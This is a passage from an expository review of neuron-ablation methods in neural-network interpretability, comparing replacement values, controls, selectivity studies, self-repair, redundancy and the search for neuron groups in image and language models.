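Optimal ablation reduces spoofing as much as any single constant can, but it can't always eliminate it, because a component that normally carries precise information may have no neutral value. Li and Janson also accept that the fitted constant may bring out mechanisms that the network didn't previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, since keeping spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity.

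Another option is to train the network with dropout, which sets random neurons to zero during training. Setting a neuron to zero afterward then recreates a condition the network was trained to handle. But dropout produces a different network from the one the researcher wanted to study, and it encourages neurons to duplicate each other's functions.

### Different replacements in the same network

Pochinkov and colleagues compared replacement values in four transformers. They randomly chose half of the neurons in the attention blocks and ablated the same ones with each method. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions and gives a range where they tried several kinds of donor. ViT classifies images, and the other three are language models.

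| Replacement | OPT | Mistral | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resample | 26.0–29.9 | 17.9–27.0 | 16.1–24.8 | 39.3 |

Peak, mean and zero ablation gave similar results, probably because most of these neurons have activations centred on zero. MLP neurons with a ReLU can't have negative activations, so their means may be much further from zero. Resampling did the most damage, but the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens, generated text or random pixels. Some of these are strange inputs, so the result is weak evidence against resampling from ordinary text or photographs. The ranking also wasn't stable. With 90% of the neurons ablated, RoBERTa's accuracy was 11.2% under zero ablation and 6.4% under peak ablation.

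Li and Janson found much larger differences between ablation methods when they ablated 156 attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, one at a time. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". The average KL divergence was 0.058 with zero ablation, 0.056 with resampling, 0.041 with the mean and 0.0035 with the optimal value. Since the optimal value removes as much information as the others, most of the damage they measured must be spoofing. The proportion may be different for single neurons, which contribute much less than a whole block.

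The choice of replacement affected the ranking of components as well as the amount of damage. Li and Janson used counterfactual ablation as a reference because it is the most careful of the older methods. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

Other experiments don't show that any one replacement is consistently the least disruptive. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zero ablation of five attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B cut performance on school maths problems by about 41% and mean ablation by about 36%, a difference within the spread between samples. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found mean ablation more variable than zero ablation, and used zero ablation for its remaining experiments.

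A counterfactual value can do more damage than zero, even though it comes from a natural sentence. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations of the most important 0.1% of MLP neurons for a task with their activations on a version of the same problem with the opposite answer. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's accuracy on language tasks fell by 19.6 points, compared with 8.5 when they used zeros and 6.2 when they used means. A likely reason is that the counterfactual value pushes the model towards the wrong answer, for example by signalling "singular" in a plural sentence, while a mean only removes support for the right one. The choice of neurons may also contribute, because Han and colleagues selected them by estimating the effect of this same replacement. In Li and Janson's experiment, the counterfactual sentences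 contained random other names, which favoured neither answer, and the replacements did less damage on average than the mean.

### Random neurons as a control

A researcher can compare the effect of ablating the neurons she is interested in with that of ablating the same number of random neurons. If ablation harms the network merely by disturbing it, both should do about the same amount of harm.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) used this random-unit control in seven language models. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, it selected the 1% of units (coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons) whose activation strength best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Zero ablation of these units lowered accuracy on new sentences by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7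 for random units. Mean ablation lowered it by 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random ones. The selected units' effect was therefore about 4.5 times that of random units under zero ablation, but only 1.4 times under mean ablation. The choice of replacement still matters with a random control, because it also changes the effect of ablating random units.

Random neurons may also be a poor match for the selected ones. With equal outgoing weights, zeroing an activation of 10 changes the next layer's input ten times as much as zeroing an activation of 1. If the selected neurons are more active than the random ones, ablating them may do more damage for this reason alone. Choosing controls from the same layer with similar activations and outgoing weights would make the comparison fairer.

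Han and colleagues used a more demanding control: neurons that matter for a different kind of task. Across six models, ablating the top neurons for one task lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain (such as language or social reasoning) by an average of 25.9 points, compared with 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. If ablation had only disrupted the models in general, accuracy should have fallen more evenly across domains. This is good evidence that the neurons have specific roles, though an unnatural state could still happen to disrupt one kind of task more than another.

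### Broken correlations

Neurons in a layer tend to vary together, and replacing one neuron's value can break this pattern. Grant and colleagues picture the activations of two neurons as points in a disc of radius r centred on the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on the edge of the disc. Taking the first neuron's value from one point and the second's from the other gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. Each value is ordinary for its neuron, but the two never occur together. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping single neurons can produce such states for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the neurons' axes, so resampling values from real inputs doesn't solve the problem.

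Li and Janson point out that a neuron's activation can usually be recovered almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any change to it is off-distribution. If that alone invalidated an experiment, hardly any ablation of a single neuron would count as evidence. They argue that an unnatural state is harmless when later layers treat the new value like the old one. A replacement probably cannot remove anything without breaking the correlations, since the only value that fits all the other neurons is close to the original.

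It therefore matters whether the unnatural part of the state affects the result. Liu and Chen (2026) tested ways of finding this out in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could switch on when an edit produced an unusual state. Liu and Chen then replaced activations to change the models' answers, which isn't ablation but raises the same problem. They knew which of these edits had worked only through a hidden pathway.

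The distance from the edited activations to the nearest natural example was a poor indicator of which edits were misleading. Its AUC, for which 0.5 is chance, never exceeded 0.62 and was below 0.5 on a task about pronouns. Liu and Chen got better results by checking later layers. They held each later neuron within the range it shows on normal inputs with the same output, and measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. This gave AUCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway drove individual neurons out of their normal range. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination of activations was unnatural, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

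In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons being active outside their normal range. This suggests that the worst form of the objection may be rare in these models, but the check is least reliable for broken correlations. In an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of successful edits in one grammar test depended on out-of-range activity. Liu and Chen found those edits through an optimisation that deliberately excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Optimal ablation has no such restriction, but it also searches for whatever value works, so its fitted constants need the same check.

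## Whether selective neurons matter to the output

A neuron that responds selectively to beds does not necessarily help the network recognise them. It is reasonable to infer that it does, because training adjusts the weights to improve the output and there is no other obvious reason for a bed detector to form. But the neuron's outgoing weights may be tiny, or later layers may get the same information from other neurons. If the network does use the neuron, ablating it should make the network worse at something, especially at recognising beds or the rooms that contain them. Two studies of image classifiers tested this in 2018 and seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

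### An index of class selectivity

The earlier of the two was by Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, the research behind Morcos and Barrett's article on neuron deletion. To compare thousands of neurons, they needed a number for selectivity. They averaged each neuron's activation over the test images of each class, took the highest class average, μ_max, and the average over all the other classes, μ_rest, and computed

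selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Suppose a neuron's average activation is 6 on bedrooms, 3 on kitchens, 2 on beaches and 1 on forests. Then μ_max is 6, μ_rest is 2, and the index is 4/8, or 0.5. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that is active for only one class scores 1.

The index doesn't measure the size of the response. If all four averages were a hundred times smaller, the neuron would still score 0.5, although it would send a much weaker signal to the next layer. The index can also give an informative neuron a low score. With ten classes, a neuron that outputs 4 for five of them and 0 for the rest separates the two halves perfectly but scores only 0.38. Morcos and colleagues recognized this second problem and repeated their tests with mutual information, which also counts information about several classes, and the results were similar.

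The index measures selectivity only for classes, but neurons can respond to other things too. A curve neuron fires on clocks, cups and bicycle wheels, so it would probably score low even if it were highly selective for curves. Morcos and colleagues say that they did not examine selectivity for features and that their results may not extend to it.

### Selective neurons and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues studied three networks: a small one trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network trained on a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet). They set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much the loss (the error score that training minimises) rose on the test images. Then they checked whether zeroing more selective neurons raised the loss more.

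Selective neurons mostly didn't matter to the output. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was 0.095, close to zero, and many highly selective neurons had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, ablating selective neurons did no more damage than ablating unselective ones.

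Part of the negative correlation may come from pooling the layers. Selectivity rose with depth, and ablation did more damage in early layers, so a pooled comparison would make selective neurons look unimportant even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. But when Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately, they found a negative relationship in the early layers. In the later layers, where one would expect object detectors, they found no relationship.

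A second line of evidence came from batch normalization, a technique that rescales each neuron's signal during training and usually improves the network. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it had less selective neurons than those trained without it, and their accuracy fell more slowly as Morcos and colleagues ablated more neurons. They suggested that highly selective neurons might even harm a network, and warned that methods based on such neurons, including activation maximisation, "may be misleading".

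If the warning were right in general, it would undermine much of the work on curve detectors and optimised images. But the experiment behind it tested whether selective neurons matter more than other neurons to performance on all classes together. A researcher who calls a neuron a bed detector is usually making a narrower claim, that the neuron matters for beds.

### The damage to particular classes

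Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) examined the narrower claim in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They ablated neurons one at a time in AlexNet and ResNet18 networks and recorded the drop in accuracy, both overall and for each class. Some of the networks classified objects, and others classified photographs of places into 365 kinds of scene.

One neuron in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer responded to beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy on scenes only slightly, from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and by 15% for bedrooms. Ablating a neuron that responded to waterfalls cut accuracy on the waterfall class by 50% and also lowered accuracy on fountains and hot springs.

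The overall drop is small because each class has the same number of test images, which makes overall accuracy the average of the 365 class accuracies. If removing a neuron lowered one class's accuracy by 23 points and changed nothing else, overall accuracy would fall by 23/365, or about 0.06 points. Judged by overall accuracy, a neuron that is vital to one kind of scene can therefore look less important than one that helps slightly with every kind.

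Such large drops were common. For more than half the neurons in the fifth layer, ablation reduced at least one class's accuracy by more than 10%. Zhou and colleagues were looking for the worst result among 365 classes, though, and some class will do badly even if an ablation only flips a few answers at random. For comparison, they therefore also ablated random directions, each a mixture of many neurons. They rotated the layer's activation space, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back. Ablating single neurons damaged the worst-affected class more than ablating random directions did, but the difference in overall accuracy was very small.

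Zhou and colleagues then tested whether a neuron's selectivity predicts how much damage removing it does. Like Morcos and colleagues, they found that removing less selective neurons reduced overall accuracy more. But when they measured damage by the drop in accuracy for the worst-affected class, removing the neurons most selective for one class did the most damage. The two analyses differed only in how they measured damage, which is strong evidence that the choice of measure explains most of the disagreement between the two studies.

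Differences in training may also contribute to the two groups' different results. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalization in their convolutional networks unless they said otherwise, while the AlexNet in most of Zhou and colleagues' examples did not use it. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization, ablating one neuron did less harm to the worst-affected class. Dropout on the fifth layer's channels reduced the harm much further and left fewer neurons that matched a recognisable concept. Training therefore partly determines how much a class depends on one neuron.

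A neuron's selectivity also helps predict which class its ablation will harm most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make this prediction on neurons from three copies of AlexNet, then tested it on neurons from two other copies. Using only the neuron's selectivity for each class, it was right for 38% of neurons, compared with 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. It was still wrong for most neurons, though some of these errors may be close, such as predicting "bedroom" for a neuron that matters most to youth hostels.

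### A few neurons for each scene

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) extends the per-class measure from single neurons to small groups. It covers a scene classifier with 512 neurons in the layer under study. For each scene, the researchers ranked the neurons by how much ablating each one harmed recognition of that scene, then removed the neurons at the top or the bottom of the ranking. Here is what happened to ski resorts, where the test was to tell them apart from other scenes and guessing would be right 50% of the time:

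| Neurons removed | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% |

Removing the top 20 left the network barely better than chance at ski resorts, but accuracy over all scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Results were similar for other scenes, where removing a class's own top 20 neurons reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average. More surprisingly, with only the top 20 of the layer's 512 neurons left, the network kept 27.7 of its original 31.4 points above chance on ski resorts, or 88% (last row of the table). By these measures, those 20 neurons are necessary for recognising ski resorts and close to sufficient.

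This is good evidence that the network relies on a few neurons for each class, but less direct evidence about selectivity, because the researchers chose the neurons by how much damage their removal did, not by what they responded to. The same is true of an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the neuron whose loss most reduced accuracy on a class. Removing five neurons reduced that accuracy by about 28% and removing ten reduced it by more than 40%, while removing random neurons made almost no difference.

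Meyes and colleagues found that some neurons in their network for handwritten digits mattered for most digits, some for particular digits, and some hardly at all.

### What ablation leaves open about selectivity

All of these experiments remove a neuron from a network that learned to work with it. They can show that the trained network depends on a selective neuron, but not that the network needed to learn selective neurons. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) makes this point, and also suggests that relying on single-neuron ablation could explain the conflicting results in the literature. In a follow-up to Morcos and colleagues' study, Amjad and others confirmed the result for single neurons, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when they removed many neurons cumulatively.

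Leavitt and Morcos took a different approach in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020). They added a penalty on class selectivity to the training objective so that they could compare networks with more and less selective neurons. In a second study, they found that reducing selectivity made networks more robust to naturalistic corruptions of the images. Selectivity may therefore harm the network as a whole. This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' results, since a network that could have done well without learning a bed detector could still depend on one if training produced it.

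### Information that a probe can find

Researchers also use linear probes to look for important neurons. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something from a group of neurons' activations, for example whether the picture shows a junco (a small bird). If the probe succeeds, those neurons carry information about juncos, but the network may not use that information.

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared probes with ablation in four image classifiers. For a given class and layer, they sorted the neurons into a four-by-four grid of equal groups by overall average activation and by selectivity, the difference between a neuron's average activation on the class and on other classes. They trained a probe on each group. Separately, they set each group's activations to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's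 ranking of answers. They did this for 50 classes in AlexNet and eight in each of the other networks.

Probes did best on groups of neurons that were either more active or less active for the class than for others. The less active neurons are informative because their low activity suggests that the class, such as "junco", is present. Yet removing them did not affect the network's ability to identify the class. Removing the group that was both most selective for the class and most active usually did the most damage, and generally far more than removing neighbouring groups. In one layer of AlexNet, removing that group lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16, while other groups also mattered in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2.

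Morcos and colleagues' selectivity index gives the same score to weak and strong neurons with the same pattern of responses. Any comparison based on it therefore mixes neurons that have large effects on the output with others that have almost none, which helps to explain the weak results for selectivity alone.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the neurons favouring other classes are useless. These neurons tend to be less active on pictures of juncos, so setting them to zero changes little there, whereas replacing them with their average activation would change more. Hayne and colleagues also averaged the damage only over pictures of the class in question. A neuron that fires for sparrows might keep the network from labelling sparrows as juncos. Removing it would then cause false alarms on pictures of sparrows, which wouldn't affect a score based only on pictures of juncos. Zhou and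 colleagues' class accuracies have the same limitation.

### Groups of neurons in large language models

Language models have no fixed list of classes, so researchers usually compare tasks instead. In an early experiment cited by Hayne and colleagues, Donnelly and Roegiest ablated a neuron that was highly selective for sentiment and saw a negligible loss of performance.

Some recent results are much more positive. As a control, Han and colleagues compared domains using 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. The table shows the average fall in accuracy for each domain, in percentage points, after they ablated the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for one task.

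| Neurons chosen for | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language neurons show the sharpest separation. For social reasoning, the difference between the two columns was not statistically significant. As an illustration, Han and colleagues zeroed a larger set of neurons in one model and asked it how a rubber band would change if left in a hot car. Zeroing the language neurons caused grammatical errors but left the physics correct, while zeroing the physical-reasoning neurons made the physics wrong but left the grammar intact.

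The results don't directly test the inference from selectivity to use, because Han and colleagues didn't choose neurons by selectivity alone. They used attribution patching, which estimates a neuron's causal effect from two versions of a problem with different answers, such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table":

attribution = (a_original − a_alternative) × g

Here g is the gradient, which measures how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if the neuron's activation rose slightly. A neuron with activations of 3 and 1 and a gradient of 0.2 has a score of 0.4. A neuron with activations of 9 and 1 is far more sensitive to the difference between "keys" and "key", but if its gradient is 0, its score is also 0. Han and colleagues point out that many neurons may respond to the difference without affecting the verb, and their method filters these neurons out.

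Results are less consistent in studies that choose units by response alone. In Kryvosheieva and colleagues' study, ablating grammar-selective units did more damage than ablating random ones. Han and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which AlKhamissi and others used a contrast borrowed from neuroscience to find language-selective neurons, and confirmed that these neurons mattered for language tasks. The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning.

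There are other reasons not to read the table as a map of single neurons. The top 0.1% contains between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model. The separation between domains also weakened as more neurons were ablated. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 0.05% reduced accuracy about 13 times as much on tasks in the same domain as on tasks in other domains, but with the top 5% the ratio was only 2.6. Less important neurons are shared more widely across domains than the most important ones.

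The "language" label may also be too broad. Five of the eight language tasks depend on telling singular from plural, and three of those test whether a noun agrees with words such as "this" and "these". Ablating neurons that track grammatical number would therefore impair several "other" language tasks, even if those neurons had little to do with language in general. Han and colleagues found that similar wording explained only part of the overlap in neurons between tasks, but this doesn't establish what the language neurons have in common.

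### Neurons for "who did what to whom"

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, report results that seem to suggest the opposite. They looked for neurons that respond to semantic roles, such as the agent (who did something) or the time (when it happened). From each layer, they chose up to 20 neurons whose responses contributed most to the patterns of activity separating the roles. To test these neurons, they asked the models questions such as "Who took a walk?" and scored how well the answers matched the correct words in the sentence.

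They first trained four small models, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters outside the embeddings (the vectors for tokens and their positions). Ablating agent neurons lowered the agent score in the two smaller models by 2.9 and 1.9 points, but raised it in the two larger ones by 1.9 and 14.4 points. Ablating time neurons lowered the time score in all four models by 2.4 to 4.9 points. Ablating location neurons made no difference, and ablating manner neurons either made no difference or appeared to help.

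These figures are weak evidence. Each comes from a single training run, and the scores were very low before any ablation. The location score was already 0 in the two smaller models, so no ablation could have lowered it. The published scores are also consistent with a test of about 104 agent questions and 41 time questions, each marked right or wrong. If the test was that small, the drops for time neurons represent one or two questions each. The rise of 14.4 points would represent 15 questions, which is harder to dismiss but could still reflect an unusually good or bad training run.

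Griffiths and Musolesi set the neurons' weights to zero and then fine-tuned the model on the task, which gave it a chance to compensate. They acknowledge that this tests whether a neuron is needed to learn the task, not whether a trained model uses it.

Their tests on existing models are more informative. They kept GPT-2 and Pythia models frozen, trained only a small output layer, and zeroed the neurons without further training. They repeated this with five random seeds and included random neurons as a control. The table shows the change in the agent score, with the standard deviation across seeds.

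| Model | Agent neurons ablated | Random neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | −8.3 ± 1.3 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | −9.4 ± 2.1 | +0.1 ± 0.8 |
| Pythia, 160 million | −1.5 ± 1.1 | +0.2 ± 0.5 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | −0.8 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 0.5 |
| Pythia, 410 million | +0.5 ± 1.5 | +0.1 ± 0.6 |

Neurons chosen by their responses clearly mattered in the smallest model of each family, but the effect faded to about zero as the models grew. Griffiths and Musolesi sometimes describe this as a reversal, but a change of +0.5 with a spread of 1.5 is not a good reason to think that removing agent neurons helps. Time neurons didn't follow the same trend. In GPT-2, ablating them lowered performance by 0.5 points in the smaller model and 3.9 in the larger one.

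The researchers suggest that larger models reorganise their representation of the agent and spread it over more neurons. A simpler explanation for part of the fading may be that larger models have wider layers, so a limit of 20 neurons per layer removes a smaller share of them. Twenty neurons are about 4% of a layer in the researchers' smallest model and 0.7% in the largest. Ablating the same share of neurons at every model size would help separate the two explanations.

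Griffiths and Musolesi's results are compatible with those of Han and colleagues. Han and colleagues removed over a thousand neurons that already had a large estimated effect on the output, while Griffiths and Musolesi removed far fewer and chose neurons based on their responses.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

A neuron can also matter to the output even when its role isn't apparent from what activates it. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes two kinds of neuron that adjust how confident a model is in its next word.

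The first kind are entropy neurons, named for the measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words. They act mainly through LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model computes its logits. An entropy neuron writes in directions that barely affect the logits directly, but its output makes the residual stream larger, so LayerNorm shrinks everything else in the stream.

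In a simplified example, the residual stream has two numbers. The first is the logit of word A relative to word B, and the second doesn't directly affect either word. The stream starts as (3, 0), and LayerNorm always rescales it to length 3, so the logit stays at 3 and the model gives A a probability of 95%. If an entropy neuron adds 4 to the second number, the stream becomes (3, 4), which has length 5. Rescaling turns it into (1.8, 2.4), and A's probability falls to 86% even though the neuron added nothing to either word's logit.

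Ablating this neuron doesn't change accuracy, because A is the top answer with or without it. Ablation may not change the average loss either. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word. If A is correct, ablating the neuron lowers the loss from 0.15 to 0.05. If B is correct, ablation raises it from 1.95 to 3.05. When A is correct about 91% of the time, these changes cancel out, and the neuron appears to have no effect. A researcher has to look separately at cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong, much as Zhou and colleagues had to look at separate classes.

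Token frequency neurons, the second kind, change how closely the model's output follows the overall frequency of words in text. The researchers found that when a model is unsure, its predictions tend to be closer to these frequencies, a sensible fallback when the context gives little guidance. They measured how much ablating such a neuron changed the loss, then measured it again while suppressing the direction that corresponds to word frequency. The effect shrank, which suggests that the neuron works at least partly through that direction. They used the same approach with LayerNorm for entropy neurons. In both cases, the evidence for the neuron's role comes from tracing its effect on the output. A list of the texts that activate the neuron most would probably not reveal that role.

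## Redundant neurons and tests of whole groups

An ablation can also show no effect because the network has another source for the same signal. Suppose neurons g and h both raise s, the model's score for the next word beginning with a vowel. The score starts at −2, each neuron adds 4, and the model converts s into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

| Neurons left | Score | Probability of a vowel |
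|---|---|---|
| g and h | 6 | 99.8% |
| g alone or h alone | 2 | 88.1% |
| Neither | −2 | 11.9% |

Removing one of the two neurons lowers the probability by 12 points and doesn't change the model's choice. Removing both lowers it by 88 points and reverses the choice. A researcher who ablated one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters much.

Gradient-based scores can mislead her in the same way, because the probability here is so close to 100% that small changes barely move it. Multiplying g's contribution by the gradient predicts that removing g will lower the log-probability by 0.01. Removing g actually lowers it by 0.12, and removing both neurons lowers it by 2.12.

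### Compensation by later layers

In this example, h does the same thing whether or not g is present. In other cases, later parts of the network change their activity after an ablation and make up for some of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. To measure it, they run the ablation twice, once with the later parts frozen at their original activations and once with them free to change. If a word's logit falls by 5 in the frozen run and by 2 in the free one, the later parts have recovered 3, or 60% of the loss.

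McGrath and others described self-repair in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). When they ablated an attention layer in a language model, a later layer often compensated for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads in several model families in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). The repair was partial, and its size varied a lot from prompt to prompt.

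Rushing and Nanda identified two sources of repair that don't require another component to take over the removed one's job. The first is LayerNorm. Removing a contribution can make the residual stream smaller, and LayerNorm then scales up everything that remains. The second is a small set of neurons that normally erase some of what a head writes. Suppose a head adds 5 to the logit of "Paris" and a later neuron responds by subtracting 3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 5, and the network has recovered 60% of the loss.

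Both studies removed attention layers or heads, which usually contribute much more than one neuron does, so they don't show how much repair follows the loss of a single neuron. But single neurons seem replaceable when a model recalls facts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

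### Necessity and sufficiency for groups

A group of neurons is necessary if removing the whole group changes the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour remains when specified other neurons are removed. In the example, the pair is necessary but neither neuron is necessary alone, and each is nearly sufficient alone.

If the score started at −6 instead of −2, each neuron would be necessary and neither would be sufficient. The probability would be 88.1% with both, 11.9% with one and 0.2% with neither. Ablating one neuron at a time would reveal this pair but miss the redundant pair.

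For whole circuits, researchers often use two related scores, faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues define them with a measure m, which in their grammar tests is the average logit difference. Write m(M) for the intact model, m(C) for the model with everything outside the circuit C ablated, m(not C) for the model with only the circuit ablated, and m(∅) for the model with everything ablated. Then

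faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(not C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside the circuit should produce the behaviour. If the intact model scores 5, the circuit alone 4.6, the model without the circuit 1.4 and the fully ablated model 1, then faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9 and completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1.

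Completeness detects redundancy that faithfulness misses. With the probability as m, a circuit containing only g from the redundant pair has a faithfulness of 0.87. Its completeness is also 0.87, because h alone does just as well. The circuit therefore leaves out half of the mechanism.

Both scores use averages, which can hide errors. Suppose the intact model scores 5 on every sentence, and the circuit alone scores 9 on half of them and 1 on the rest. The circuit's average is also 5, so its faithfulness is a perfect 1, even though it doesn't match the model on any sentence. Measuring KL divergence on each sentence avoids this problem because a divergence can't be negative, so errors can't cancel.

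### Searching for groups that work together

Testing a group is easier than finding one, since a network has far too many possible groups to try. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for neurons that tend to matter together. They ran ten million passages through the model and scored each MLP neuron at the last token by

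score = |activation × gradient of log p(top word)|

where the top word is the model's most probable next token. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. Because the ranking is within layers, a redundant neuron can make the list even if its score is small. They then linked pairs of neurons that appeared together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the linked neurons into groups of up to 128.

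They tested the groups on another ten million passages, using zero ablation at the last token only. If p is the intact model's distribution over next tokens and S is a set of layers that the group spans, the three tests are:

- **Necessity:** KL(p ‖ p with the group's neurons in S removed), which should be at least 0.7.
- **Sufficiency:** KL(p ‖ p with only the group left in S), which should be at most 0.2.
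- **Layer necessity:** KL(p ‖ p with the group and the other neurons in S removed), which should be at least 0.7.

The test of layer necessity is needed because, if the layers in S didn't matter for a prompt, any group of neurons would count as sufficient for that prompt, even an empty one. The researchers also identified 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the most important for more than 20% of passages. They kept any of these that were in S active during the tests of sufficiency and layer necessity.

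### Six neurons that follow "an"

One group of six neurons, each in a different layer from 2 to 14, helps the model predict a word that begins with a vowel after "an". Normally, the model gives "essential" a 75% probability of following "Diagnostic services play an". Ablating the group changes the top prediction to "crucial", which is ungrammatical after "an".

Shilov and colleagues tested the six neurons on 8,000 passages ending in the article "an", chosen without regard to whether the group mattered on them. The median divergences were:

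| MLP neurons removed from the six layers | Median KL |
|---|---|
| The six | 4.99 |
| All except the six and four "always on" neurons | 0.053 |
| All except the four "always on" neurons | 3.15 |

For scale, if a model is certain of a word, the divergence is 4.99 when an ablation lowers that word's probability to 0.7% and about 0.05 when it lowers it only to 95%. Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. The six layers contain 86,016 MLP neurons, so this is strong evidence that a tiny group of them accounts for most of the layers' effect on this choice.

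Oddly, removing the six neurons did more damage than removing them along with almost everything else in their layers. Perhaps some of the other neurons favour words like "crucial", and the six normally outweigh them. Removing the six made little difference in set phrases such as "to give you an example", so the group isn't needed every time.

To see what each of the six neurons contributes, Shilov and colleagues took 100 passages on which the group had passed the tests. They kept all other MLP neurons in the six layers switched off, except the "always on" ones, and tried all 64 on/off combinations of the six.

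| Removed from the group | Mean KL |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one neuron | 0.06–0.07 |
| The neurons in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| The neurons in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 has the strongest effect on its own. Keeping it and removing the other five gives a divergence of 0.68, compared with 4.56 when all six are removed. Yet removing it alone does almost no damage. Keeping only the neurons in layers 5 and 12 gives a divergence of about 0.2, so these two can largely replace it even without the other three.

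Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. The experiment locates the redundancy unusually well because the other neurons in those layers were already off and couldn't take over. But it doesn't separate redundancy from compensation. A later member of the group may become more active when an earlier one is removed, and the researchers would have to freeze the later members to test this.

A group that copies names from earlier in the text behaves very differently. In a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", ablating the group's seven neurons makes the model continue with the generic word "location" instead of "Delta". Removing just one neuron, in layer 23, raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so a single-neuron ablation would have revealed that neuron's crucial role. Redundancy therefore varies between groups, and a researcher can't assume that it explains every ablation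 that has no effect.

### How much of the model these groups explain

At least one group passed the three tests on 10.3% of the held-out passages, and groups of at most 16 neurons alone covered 6.7%. A single group passed in at least four layers at once on 8.7% of passages, and in at least twelve on 3.3%.

Some of this coverage may be due to chance, because a passage counts as covered if any of thousands of groups passes in any of the layer sets tried. As a control, the researchers swapped neurons between groups within each layer, which kept the groups' sizes and layers the same. With groups found from one million passages, the shuffled groups covered 2.91% of passages and the real ones covered 9.94%. The real groups clearly do better, but which neurons are grouped together can't explain all of their coverage.

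"Covered" is also a narrow term, because sufficiency applies only to the layers tested. Everything else stays intact, including the attention blocks and the MLP neurons in other layers. A group that passes in one layer therefore accounts only for that layer's contribution to one prediction. This does not show that 128 neurons can do the model's work on a tenth of all text.

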